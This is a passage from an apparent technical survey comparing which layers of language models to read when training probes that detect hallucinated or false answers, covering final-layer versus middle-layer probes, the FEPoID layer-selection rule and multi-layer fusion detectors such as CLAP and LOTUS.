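The three depths look equally good only because none of the probes was measurably better than guessing, so the comparison can't rank the layers or show that reading the final one loses little accuracy. On MMLU, all three probes for Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 82.3%. The model answered about 82% of the questions correctly, so a probe that called every answer correct would score the same.

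The hidden states are probably not the problem, because the proposed method did well on the same answers. For each token of an answer, it pushes the final hidden state in the direction that makes that token less probable, in five steps of increasing size, and recomputes the token probabilities after each step. A small network then predicts whether the answer is correct from 75 measurements per token, such as how far the state had to move before the model would have chosen a different token. The idea is that a correct answer should take a larger push to change.

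This approach suits the final layer because the researcher only has to repeat the unembedding step to get new probabilities after changing the hidden state. Changing an intermediate hidden state would mean rerunning all the layers above it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues perturbed only the final hidden state and suggest other layers as future work. Their results show that the final layer contains useful information about correctness, but not how it compares with other layers.

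### How much accuracy the final layer costs

Lee and colleagues trained probes at each layer of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used paired true and false texts from three datasets: 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from the dialogue part of HaluEval, and 5,848 from FaithDial, a set of information-seeking dialogues. Each probe was a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, with a strong penalty on large weights, scored by five-fold cross-validation. To check that the probes were not just measuring length, Lee and colleagues also tested word count alone, which gave an AUROC of at most 0.61.

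The scores below are averages over the three models.

| Layer read | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Random | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Best in hindsight | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

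The last layer trails the best layer by 0.034 on the reported means. The gap is probably 0.036, because the last layer's three scores average 0.916 and Lee and colleagues give 0.036 in their significance tests. The best layer scored significantly higher in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Part of that lead could be luck, since Lee and colleagues picked the best layer in hindsight. When they repeated their procedure with stricter cross-validation, the estimates changed by no more than 0.010, so luck can't explain most of the lead. The middle layer is a cleaner comparison because its position is fixed in advance. It beat the last layer on every dataset, by 0.023 on the reported means.

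The gap of 0.034 understates how much better the best-layer probe is, because AUROC flattens out in this range. If the scores were bell-shaped, the last layer's 0.918 would correspond to an SNR of 1.97 and the best layer's 0.952 to one of 2.35, which is about a fifth higher. With equal spread in both groups and a cut-off that catches 90% of the false texts, the last-layer probe would wrongly flag about 25% of the true texts and the best-layer probe about 14%. That is a considerable difference for someone who has to check every flagged text by hand.

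On HaluEval and FaithDial, the last layer scored lower than a layer picked at random, which is stronger evidence against reading only the final layer. This should not happen if the last state gathered everything useful from earlier layers in a form that a linear probe could read.

Even so, 0.918 is a good result, almost equal to the 0.919 that Azaria and Mitchell's neural network scored on the best layer in the same tests. A poor choice of probe can therefore lower the score as much as a poor choice of layer. Methods that used no labels did far worse. The best of them, asking the model whether the text is true, averaged 0.66, and contrast-consistent search averaged 0.54.

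### Does stronger regularisation close the gap?

The last layer might do worse only because probes overfit more there. If so, a heavier penalty on large weights should help it more than it helps the best layer. Lee and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, with instruction-tuned models in place of the base models. Their logistic regression minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (total error on the training examples)

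where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A smaller C makes the training errors count for less and the penalty for more. They compared C = 1 with C = 0.001, the value behind the results in the previous table. The SNR values here come from the bell-curve formula and are approximate.

| | AUROC, C = 1 | AUROC, C = 0.001 | SNR, C = 1 | SNR, C = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.889 | 0.921 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
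| Best layer in hindsight | 0.935 | 0.957 | 2.14 | 2.43 |
| Gap | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The stronger penalty raised the last layer's AUROC by 0.032 and the best layer's by 0.022, so the gap shrank by about a fifth. The reduction was similar on all three datasets, and FaithDial still had a gap of 0.048. The gap in SNR did not shrink, however, because both layers gained nearly the same amount. The best layer gained less AUROC because it was already on the flatter part of the curve of AUROC against SNR.

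Studies that regularise their probes weakly therefore exaggerate the final layer's deficit in AUROC. But the test gives little support to the idea that overfitting causes most of the deficit. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, didn't remove it either. It reached 0.908 on the last layer, which is below the well-regularised linear probe, and 0.950 on the best layer.

When Lee and colleagues first compressed the hidden states to the 64 directions along which they varied most, the network lost 0.025 at the last layer and 0.012 at the best layer. This fits the explanation that late layers add a lot of variation unrelated to truth. The 64 directions kept would then be less useful at the last layer, so discarding the others would do more harm.

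The final layer might do better under other conditions. Lee and colleagues applied the same two penalties at both layers, and the final layer may need a different penalty. More training data might also help. In the base models, the gap between the layers was smallest on HaluEval (0.025), which has by far the most examples, and larger on FaithDial (0.037) and TruthfulQA (0.045). But the datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that more data would help.

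Convenience is a weak reason to choose the last layer over the middle one. Finding the middle layer only requires dividing the number of layers by two, and Lee and colleagues recommend it as the default for people who don't want to search for the best layer. A probe there also needs only half the model's computation.

The stronger reason for reading the final layer is the link between its hidden state and the answer. That link hardly matters in Lee and colleagues' experiments, because the models wrote no answers. Lee and colleagues also warn that the direction they found in paired texts did not carry over to answers a model wrote itself. Their measurements therefore don't contradict Ji and colleagues, and late layers may still be the best choice for a probe that reads the end of a question.

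## The case for choosing the layer anew for each model and task

How well a fixed layer works depends on the model, the dataset and the task, so some researchers conclude that anyone training a probe should choose its layer each time. Xie et al. (2022) proposed something similar before Azaria and Mitchell's paper appeared. They wanted to reduce the computation needed to adapt a language model to a new classification task, and looked for layers where hidden states vary little within a class relative to how much they vary between classes. *Truth is Universal* later used a similar ratio, and both calculations need labelled examples.

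Wang and colleagues wanted a rule that works without labels. They tested several existing measures, found none of them reliable and proposed their own, based on the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states.

### Where the best layers fall

Wang and colleagues used five models: Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. The models answered questions from CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA, which supply a passage to answer from, and from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, which supply only the question. The two instruction-tuned models also summarised texts from HaluEval and from CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles.

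For each question-answering dataset, the researchers trained a probe (a small neural network) at every layer to read the last token of the answer. They used 9,000 labelled answers for training, 1,000 for validation and between 7,405 and 10,000 for testing. The best layer was consistently intermediate, but its position varied substantially between models and datasets.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) report the exact position of the best layer for three sizes of the Qwen3 model. They trained linear probes on the models' answers to TriviaQA, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions), and picked the best layer using 1,000 validation examples. The table gives that layer's median relative depth, with the median number of layers above it in brackets.

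| Median over | Probe reads before the answer | Probe reads after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers), three datasets | 0.68 (9) | 0.68 (9) |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers), three datasets | 0.69 (11) | 0.69 (11) |
| Qwen3-32B (64 layers), three datasets | 0.83 (11) | 0.89 (7) |
| TriviaQA, three models | 0.58 (15) | 0.68 (15) |
| GSM8K, three models | 0.69 (11) | 0.69 (9) |
| MedQA, three models | 0.83 (9) | 0.89 (3) |

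Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers back from the end, because that number is more stable across model sizes than relative depth. Its median ranges only from 7 to 11 across models, but from 3 to 15 across datasets, so it doesn't provide a fixed rule either. Each median also comes from just three values, some of which are unreliable. On MedQA, the linear probe for the smallest model had a near-chance test AUROC of 0.51, so its "best" layer was probably an accident.

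A selection rule doesn't have to find the exact best layer, since nearby layers often score almost as well. When Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on paired texts from TruthfulQA, layer 18 scored highest with 0.943, and all five layers from 17 to 21 scored above 0.93. Choosing a layer from the wrong part of the model lowers the score much more. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used the hidden states of four "observer" models to judge responses, and reading the final layer instead of the selected one lowered AUROC by between 0.054 and 0.078. It tested only seven layers per model, all in the upper half. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest of these layers scored highest, so an even lower layer might have done better.

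### Candidate signs of a good layer

Wang and colleagues began with four hypotheses about why intermediate layers do well and matched each to one or more measures. They drew partly on *Layer by Layer*, which found that intermediate layers often outperform the final layer on a wide range of tasks and proposed measures of layer quality to explain this.

The first hypothesis is that intermediate layers hold richer and more varied information about meaning. The matching measure is effective rank, which counts the directions along which hidden states spread out. The researcher stacks the hidden states of all texts into a matrix, computes its singular values (the amount of spread along each direction) and divides each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is then

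exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the total, but only 1.2 when one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each. The rule selects the layer with the highest effective rank, because a linear probe is more likely to be able to separate classes when the data occupy more directions.

According to the second hypothesis, some layers contain features that suit the task. Three measures test this, and all of them need labels:

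- Validation loss is the error of a trained probe on held-out examples. The rule selects the layer where it is lowest.
- Relative gradient norm is the length of the gradient of the validation loss divided by the length of the probe's weight vector. The gradient gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the loss fastest. The rule selects the layer with the largest value, on the assumption that a probe learns more efficiently there. A large gradient could also mean that the probe fits badly.
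- Gradient consistency across examples is the measure that Wang and colleagues call SNR. The rule again selects the largest value.

The two gradient measures come from research on which layers to fine-tune, which is a different problem from choosing where to read.

The third hypothesis is that intermediate layers compress redundant information. Its measure is curvature, the average angle between consecutive steps on the path formed by the hidden states of successive tokens. Each step is the difference between one state and the next. A straight path has zero curvature, and the rule selects the layer with the straightest paths.

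The last hypothesis is that the best layers have a high capacity for information, which Wang and colleagues measure by intrinsic dimension.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many independent directions a set of hidden states varies in within a small neighborhood. It can be lower than the effective rank. For example, points on a rolled-up sheet of paper spread out in three directions, but points in a small patch of the sheet spread out in only two.

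Wang and colleagues use an estimator called TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each hidden state to its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂, and relies on their ratio, μ = r₂/r₁. Each hidden state comes from a different text.

Suppose the points fill *d* dimensions evenly in the neighbourhood of some hidden state. Draw a ball around that state that just reaches its second neighbour. The first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside. A ball with a radius *m* times smaller has a volume m^d times smaller, so the chance that the first neighbour lies within the smaller ball is 1/m^d. Hence

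P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

In one dimension, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest in half of all cases. In ten dimensions, this happens in about one in a thousand cases, because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface.

Taking logarithms gives

−ln P(μ > m) = d × ln m

A plot of the left side against ln m should therefore be a straight line through the origin with slope *d*. The researcher can fit this line by regression, and no step of the method uses the labels. For instance, *d* is ln 2 / ln 1.05, or about 14, if half of the ratios exceed 1.05, and about 7 if half exceed 1.10.

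*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) studied how intrinsic dimension changes with depth in five language models. Earlier work had found an early peak followed by a valley and, less consistently, a second peak. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with one peak in the intermediate layers and often a higher one near the output. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, and that the second appears because the model recovers details of wording as it gets closer to predicting the next token. If so, choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension will often select one too close to the output.

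### The first effective peak

Their own rule is called FEPoID, for First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension. It has one setting, the length *w* of a look-ahead window, and works as follows:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer.
2. List the local peaks, meaning layers with a higher value than both neighbours.
3. Look at the next *w* layers after each peak, or as many as remain. Discard the peak if the values within this window rise at every step and the last one is higher than the peak.
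4. Select the earliest peak that survives. If none does, select the earliest peak of all.

Consider an invented 12-layer model with a window of three layers.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 16 |

The intrinsic dimension peaks at layers 2, 6 and 11. After layer 2 the values are 8, 10 and 13, which rise at every step and end above layer 2's value of 9, so the rule discards layer 2 as a small bump on the way up. After layer 6 they are 14, 12 and 13, which is not a steady rise, so the rule keeps layer 6 and selects it. Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension would have selected layer 11.

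Because the rule requires a rise at every step, a small dip can change which layer it selects. If the value at layer 4 were 7.5 instead of 10, the values after layer 2 would be 8, 7.5 and 13. They would still end well above the peak, but the rule would select layer 2 because of the dip. A longer window can have the same effect. With the original values and a window of six, the values after layer 2 rise to 15 and then fall, so the rule again keeps layer 2.

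Wang and colleagues used a seven-layer window for most models and a three-layer window for the smallest. They report that AUROC changed little over a wide range of window lengths, so such accidents may be rare in practice.

### Results on questions and summaries

The table gives the AUROC of the probe at the layer each measure selected, averaged over the five question-answering datasets.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
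|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.6860 | 0.7394 | 0.7013 | 0.6696 | 0.6102 |
| Curvature | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.7695 | 0.7204 | 0.7022 |
| Validation loss | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.7853 | 0.7536 | 0.7105 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.6879 | 0.7713 | 0.7240 | 0.7008 | 0.6339 |
| Gradient consistency | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.6320 | 0.6145 | 0.6361 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.7373 | 0.7238 | 0.6476 |
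| FEPoID | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.7895 | 0.7542 | 0.7061 |

FEPoID has the highest average in four of the five models, with validation loss close behind, and validation loss has the highest average in the smallest model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FEPoID leads validation loss by 0.0003, which is far too small to be meaningful, since a single AUROC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.005 with 10,000 test answers. The lead over validation loss is largest in Mistral, at 0.0074, but curvature is closer to FEPoID there than validation loss is.

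FEPoID scored higher than validation loss in 11 of the 25 pairings of model and dataset and lower in 7. The two scored exactly the same in the other 7, presumably because both had selected the same layer. FEPoID's worst result against validation loss was on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it scored 0.7516 and validation loss scored 0.7861. The layer it chose was therefore at least three points below the best one available, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that the rule consistently finds optimal or near-optimal layers. When they cut each answer off after its first sentence, FEPoID scored higher on average in all five models, but by no more than 0.006.

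The case for the first peak over the highest one is much stronger. FEPoID beat choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension by three to six points in every model. On TriviaQA with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension had an AUROC of 0.62, while FEPoID's layer reached 0.81. These results fit the idea that the late peak has little to do with truthfulness, and they show that a bad selection rule can lower AUROC substantially.

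Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by training logistic regressions at the layer FEPoID selects in Llama-3.1-8B and at the three layers on each side. FEPoID's layer was best, or within about 0.002 of the best, at predicting whether answers were correct. The evidence that it specialises in abstract meaning is weaker. All seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984 at sorting news articles by topic, and the layer just below FEPoID's was slightly better than it at sorting descriptions of people, places and things into 14 categories.

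Some scores in that test also change sharply from one layer to the next. On PsiLoQA, the AUROC was 0.885 at FEPoID's layer, 0.792 at the next and 0.856 at the one after. Noise in training the probes seems a more likely cause than information becoming unreadable at one layer and readable again at the next. If so, small differences between selected layers deserve even less weight.

FEPoID won more clearly on summarisation. On Mistral's summaries, it averaged 0.7711 over the two datasets, compared with 0.7409 for curvature and 0.7116 for validation loss. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's summaries, the order was similar but all the scores were poor, with 0.6080 for FEPoID, 0.5997 for the highest intrinsic dimension and 0.5910 for validation loss.

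FEPoID's six-point lead over validation loss is substantial, but validation loss is not the best way to use labels here. It depends on the probabilities a probe assigns, while AUROC depends only on their order. A probe that gives every false summary a 0.99 chance of being false and every true one a 0.97 chance has a perfect AUROC and a high loss. Wang and colleagues' list of measures doesn't include the obvious alternative, selecting the layer with the highest AUROC on the validation examples. Their results therefore don't show that FEPoID would beat an ordinary layer sweep.

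They also tried the rule on a vision transformer that classifies images. The model's accuracy rose through to the last layer, and its intrinsic dimension peaked one layer earlier, at the layer FEPoID selected. So the rule can select a late layer when late layers are best, though this is only one case.

### What a layer sweep costs

Wang and colleagues reject testing every layer in full because of the computation required. Their own timings suggest that simple probes require little. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, estimating intrinsic dimension at all 32 layers took about 10 seconds per dataset. Effective rank took 27 seconds, curvature 45 and each gradient measure 58. Validation loss took 30 seconds, including training all 32 probes. Choosing the layer by intrinsic dimension, as FEPoID does, therefore saves about 20 seconds per model and dataset, which is little compared with the time needed to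 generate and label 10,000 answers.

A cross-validated sweep also takes little compute. With five folds and 32 layers, it requires 160 small probes. Lee and colleagues report a time of 30 seconds for 5,000 examples, including this step. They point out that a sweep on a separate held-out set would not save compute, since it also needs a probe at every layer, and would leave fewer examples for training.

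The argument about computing time is more convincing for elaborate detectors. Mrykhin and Malykh's main method inserts trainable vectors into the model's input, so every training step has to run through the language model. Training one detector took about 85 minutes of GPU time for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. At that rate, training a detector for each of the larger model's 64 layers would take 72 days. A quick sweep with linear probes could narrow the choice first, if both kinds of detector do best at similar layers.

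FEPoID's other advantage, that it needs no labels, is limited because training the probe requires them anyway. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 9,000 labelled answers per question-answering dataset, and anyone with that many can also use them to compare layers.

Selecting a layer without labels could be more useful when labels are scarce. With 1,000 validation examples, an AUROC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.015, which is small enough to find the right region of the model. With 100 examples the standard error is about 0.05, and a sweep could easily pick a poor layer. Methods such as contrast-consistent search have no labels, so they can't use an ordinary sweep. But Wang and colleagues always had thousands of labels, so they did not test FEPoID where it would help most. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues,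 2026) offers a layer selector with one version for labelled data and another for unlabelled data.

FEPoID ignores the labels and selects a layer using intrinsic dimension, which depends only on the hidden states. For a given set of texts, it therefore selects the same layer whatever the probe is meant to detect. This is a drawback because the best layer can depend on the probe's target. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) trained separate probes for two kinds of conflict that arise when a model calls software tools, one over which tool to select and the other over the names of the tool's arguments. Tool-selection conflicts were easiest to detect in the middle-to-late layers, while detection of argument-name conflicts generally peaked later.

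The same study shows how to make a labelled sweep less dependent on luck. It chose both the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights by validation accuracy, and when several layers came within 0.2 percentage points of the best, it took the earliest. It repeated this with five random seeds, used the median layer and reported the range.

Any selection rule should at least beat a random choice. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) used a published criterion to choose several "critical" layers for its detector, and later tried one random set of layers in the model SmolLM2. The random set did as well or better on precision, recall and F1. One draw in one model doesn't refute the criterion, but it shows why the comparison is necessary. Wang and colleagues' tables include neither a random layer nor the middle one. Lee and colleagues tested both on paired texts, where using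 the middle layer gave about two thirds of the improvement that the best layer in hindsight gave over a random one. Even a perfect selection rule would therefore improve on the middle layer by about one AUROC point.

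## The case for combining all layers

A researcher who selects one layer discards whatever the others contain. Layer fusion avoids this by feeding hidden states from several layers into one detector. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, expect the most useful layers to differ from task to task. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, say the signal can also vary in position and strength from one response to the next. If they are right, the layer that works best across a dataset is not the best one for some of its answers. Fusion also lets the researcher build a detector without knowing the best layer beforehand.

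Another argument for combining layers is that the final hidden state may not show how the model reached it. A model might copy a name from the question in one answer and retrieve it from its weights in another, and the two final states could still look alike. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the updates between layers instead of the states themselves.

Guo and colleagues combine layers by averaging the scores of separate probes. The methods in this section learn from several layers jointly, so they can also use relations between layers.

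### What several layers can add

A layer can be useful in combination even if it contains no information about truth. A probe can cancel noise along the truth direction if it can measure the same noise separately, and a probe that combines layers can take that measurement from another layer. Suppose one reading at layer 12 depends only on the topic of the text, and one at layer 20 is the same number plus a truth signal. Subtracting the first from the second leaves only the truth signal.

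A probe on layer 20 alone could do equally well if that layer's hidden state also encoded the topic along another direction. Combining layers therefore helps only when later layers have obscured the earlier content, or when there are too few training examples for the probe to detect it.

Combining layers also multiplies the number of inputs, which increases the risk of overfitting. The 32 hidden states of Llama-2-7B at one token position contain 131,072 numbers, so most fusion methods shrink the input before classifying it.

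### Concatenation and learned layer weights

The most direct method joins the hidden states end to end and trains one linear classifier on the result:

p = σ(w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + w_L · h_L + b)

This classifier can already do the subtraction in the example by giving two layers opposite weights, and it can use any other change between layers that a linear formula can express.

Suresh and colleagues tested a smaller version that uses a learned matrix to reduce each layer's hidden state to 128 numbers, then joins the results. For Llama-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, this gives 4,096 numbers, as many as in one of the model's hidden states. The AUROC (times 100) was 82.7 on TriviaQA and 87.0 on Natural Questions, compared with 82.0 and 85.9 for a linear probe on the last layer.

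They also tried keeping only the largest value of each hidden-state dimension across all layers. This scored 77.4 and 82.9, well below the last-layer probe, so combining layers crudely can be worse than reading one layer.

Another option is to learn how much each layer should count. In a simple form, a small network *g* turns each hidden state into a short code, and the detector classifies the weighted sum

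α₁ g(h₁) + α₂ g(h₂) + … + α_L g(h_L)

where training sets the weights α as well as the network. If one layer is much better than the rest, its weight can grow until the detector practically reads that layer alone.

Preiß built detectors that use one network for all layers and learn how much weight to give each layer. Some versions also compare the codes of different layers by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. He tried 130 versions and tested two further, one with the cosine comparison and one without. His best F1 score on HaluEval was 0.82. Across eight language models, the version without the comparison performed consistently, while the other did worse on larger models and on data with very unequal numbers of true and false examples.

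Preiß reports that his method beat, on average, all the other internal-layer detectors he implemented. This supports his design as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the layer weights contribute. To measure that, he would have to compare his detector with the same network reading only the best single layer.

### Attention across layers

With fixed weights, layer 14 counts equally for every text. Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP), the method that Suresh and colleagues propose, lets the weights depend on the answer. It works as follows:

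1. Record the hidden state after every layer at the last token of the answer, the marker with which the model ends its reply. Llama-7B yields 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers.
2. Multiply each vector by a learned matrix to reduce it to 128 numbers. The parameter counts imply that all layers share the same matrix.
3. Put a learned "summary" vector in front, which makes a sequence of 33 vectors.
4. Pass the sequence through a small transformer encoder with one or two layers. Its attention blocks compare the vectors with each other and mix them in proportions that depend on their content.
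5. Feed the encoder's output for the summary vector to a linear classifier, which estimates whether the answer is a hallucination.

Steps 3 and 4 treat the language model's layers like the words of a sentence. The encoder can learn, for instance, to give layer 20 more weight when layer 12 shows a certain pattern. Training adjusts the matrix, the summary vector, the encoder and the classifier together, using only the labels of the answers. For Llama-7B, these parts have 862,000 parameters in total with one encoder layer and 1.1 million with two.

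Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five models: Llama-7B, its fine-tuned versions Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, Gemma-2B, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions without any reference text, and reasoned step by step through yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. For the first two datasets, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

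The first two datasets each had 5,000 training questions and 1,800 test questions, but StrategyQA had only 1,832 and 458. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got more than 95% of Natural Questions wrong, so the researchers left out that combination.

The table shows AUROC times 100, averaged over the datasets, for greedy answers, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The attention head is the one that did best on validation data. The entropy column uses only the model's output probabilities.

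| Model | Last layer, linear probe | Last layer, neural network | Selected attention head | Output entropy | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 77.7 | 77.2 | 64.0 | 69.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 | 78.6 | 86.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 88.4 | 88.2 | 78.0 | 80.4 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 70.2 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 62.8 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.1 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 68.1 |

CLAP beat both last-layer probes in all five models, but its lead over the linear probe was only 0.1 to 2.5 points. CLAP did worse than the selected attention head in Gemma-2B and worse than output entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

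CLAP's lead over the linear probe varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CLAP led by 3 points on TriviaQA (86.3 to 83.3), while on StrategyQA neither was better than guessing. In Alpaca-7B, nearly all of the lead came from StrategyQA, where CLAP scored 84.2 and the linear probe 80.1. That test set has 458 answers, so a single score has a standard error of about 2 points, although comparing the two methods on the same answers is more precise. CLAP beat the linear probe in 10 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset, lost in 3 and tied in one.

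Suresh and colleagues also had each model answer every question another eight or ten times, choosing tokens partly at random, because they wanted a detector that could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. When they added these sampled answers to the training data and tested on sampled answers, CLAP beat the last-layer linear probe by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. The neural network on the last layer came closer to CLAP and tied with it in Vicuna-7B. But these scores appear to pool the answers to all questions, so a detector could also raise its score by recognising which questions are hard.

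To measure the practical effect of these leads, the researchers used each detector to decide when to replace an answer. If a detector flagged the greedy answer, the model answered again with DoLa, which generates text by contrasting the last layer's predictions with those of earlier layers. On TriviaQA and StrategyQA together, 61.1% of Llama-7B's final answers were free of hallucination with CLAP, compared with 60.2% with the last-layer linear probe. For Alpaca-7B, the figures were 53.4% and 51.6%.

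### Comparing with the best single layer

A detector that beats the last layer has not shown that combining layers helps, because a probe on one better layer might beat the last layer by just as much. CLAP's lead has two parts:

CLAP − last layer = (best single layer − last layer) + (CLAP − best single layer)

Only the second part measures what the combination adds. CLAP's lead over the linear probe averaged 1.3 points across the five models. Lee and colleagues measured the first part at more than 3 points for paired texts. Their task was different, so their figure doesn't apply directly here, but if the first part were even half that large, it would exceed CLAP's entire lead and the second part would be negative.

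Suresh and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer and selected the most accurate one on validation data, but they report how CLAP compares with it only for datasets that the detectors had not trained on. On familiar data, they compare CLAP with two other kinds of selected probe. One reads a selected attention head, and CLAP beat it in four of the five models and trailed it by 0.8 points in Gemma-2B. But the head is a poor substitute for the best layer, because its probe did worse than the linear probe on the last layer in three of the models.

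The other comparison is closer to the one needed, but it covers only Gemma-2B, with greedily decoded answers to TriviaQA questions and 2,000 training examples. The researchers trained probes at two points in every layer. Each probe used 20 tokens of the answer, with learned weights for the tokens. The probe that did best on validation data scored 77.7, a classifier that combined all the probes scored 77.3, and CLAP scored 76.3.

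The selected probe had an advantage over CLAP because it read 20 tokens instead of one. But the classifier that combined all the probes read the same 20 tokens from every layer and showed no gain over the best probe. The 0.4-point difference means little because the selected probe's score varied by about 1.2 points between training runs.

Attention doesn't seem to be what helps on familiar data either. On Llama-7B, CLAP scored 82.0 on TriviaQA and 86.6 on Natural Questions, slightly below plain concatenation of the projected states, which needs half as many parameters. According to Suresh and colleagues, the benefit of attention is that CLAP works well on new datasets.

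### Reading layers and tokens together

CLAP reads only the last token, but an error is often in a few words in the middle of an answer. ACT-ViT, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues introduced in 2025, reads every token at every layer. This gives a grid of layers by tokens, like an image, except that each "pixel" contains thousands of numbers instead of three colour values.

According to Sharma and colleagues, who reran the method, ACT-ViT first shrinks the grid to a fixed size by keeping the largest values in each region. They used 8 rows for the layers and 20 columns for the tokens. A small vision transformer, a network designed for images, then classifies the smaller grid. Training adjusts the whole network using the labels.

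Sharma and colleagues propose a method of their own, LOTUS, which compresses the grid without using any labels. It reads nine neighbouring layers, blocks 15 to 23, so it fuses part of the model rather than all of it. In each layer it reduces the tokens of an answer to a few statistics for every dimension of the hidden state:

- the highest value that any token reaches
- the 95th and 5th percentiles over the tokens
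- the same two percentiles for the change from this layer to the next

Each group of statistics forms a matrix *X* with one row per layer. A technique called Tucker decomposition then compresses the matrix from both sides:

G = Uᵀ X V

Here *U* combines the nine layers into five mixtures, and *V* combines the thousands of dimensions into 64. The method chooses *U* and *V* to preserve as much of the variation among the training answers as possible. *G* has 5 × 64 = 320 entries. The third group has only four mixtures, or 4 × 64 = 256 entries, because nine layers have eight changes between them. The three groups together give 320 + 320 + 256 = 896 numbers. A random forest trained on the labels uses these numbers to classify each answer by a vote of 200 decision trees.

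Treating layers and dimensions separately takes far fewer parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the matrices *U* and *V* have 1.3 million entries in total, while principal component analysis (PCA), which would compress each whole matrix at once, needs 52 million for an output of the same size. With all the training data, LOTUS beat PCA by only 0.3 points on average over four settings, but with a tenth of the training questions, it beat PCA by 2.7 points.

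Sharma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to every question in four datasets. Averaged over the eight model-dataset pairs, two detectors that combine layers, LOTUS and ACT-ViT, reached AUROCs of 86.1 and 84.9. HARP, a detector by Hu and colleagues that reads only the last layer, reached 78.9. Taken alone, these results suggest that combining layers helps considerably.

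For two of the datasets, the researchers also used PCA to reduce the best single layer to 896 numbers and applied the same random forest. TyDiQA, in the table below, is a set of questions, each paired with a passage that contains the answer.

| Detector | Layers read | Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5, TyDiQA | Llama-3.1, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1, TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Last | 77.5 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 75.0 |
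| ACT-ViT | All, shrunk to 8 rows | 85.4 | 82.8 | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| LOTUS | Nine | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 82.5 |
| PCA on the average of the nine layers | Nine | 87.9 | 87.0 | 88.3 | 80.9 |
| PCA on the best single layer | One | 88.1 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 83.1 |

LOTUS beat the best single layer in two of the four settings and lost in the other two. Its average lead was 0.1 points, while its scores typically varied by one or two points between random splits of the data. The single-layer detector also did at least as well as ACT-ViT in all four settings. If the researchers picked the best layer by its test score, the single-layer results are a little too high, but probably not by enough to hide a large benefit from combining layers.

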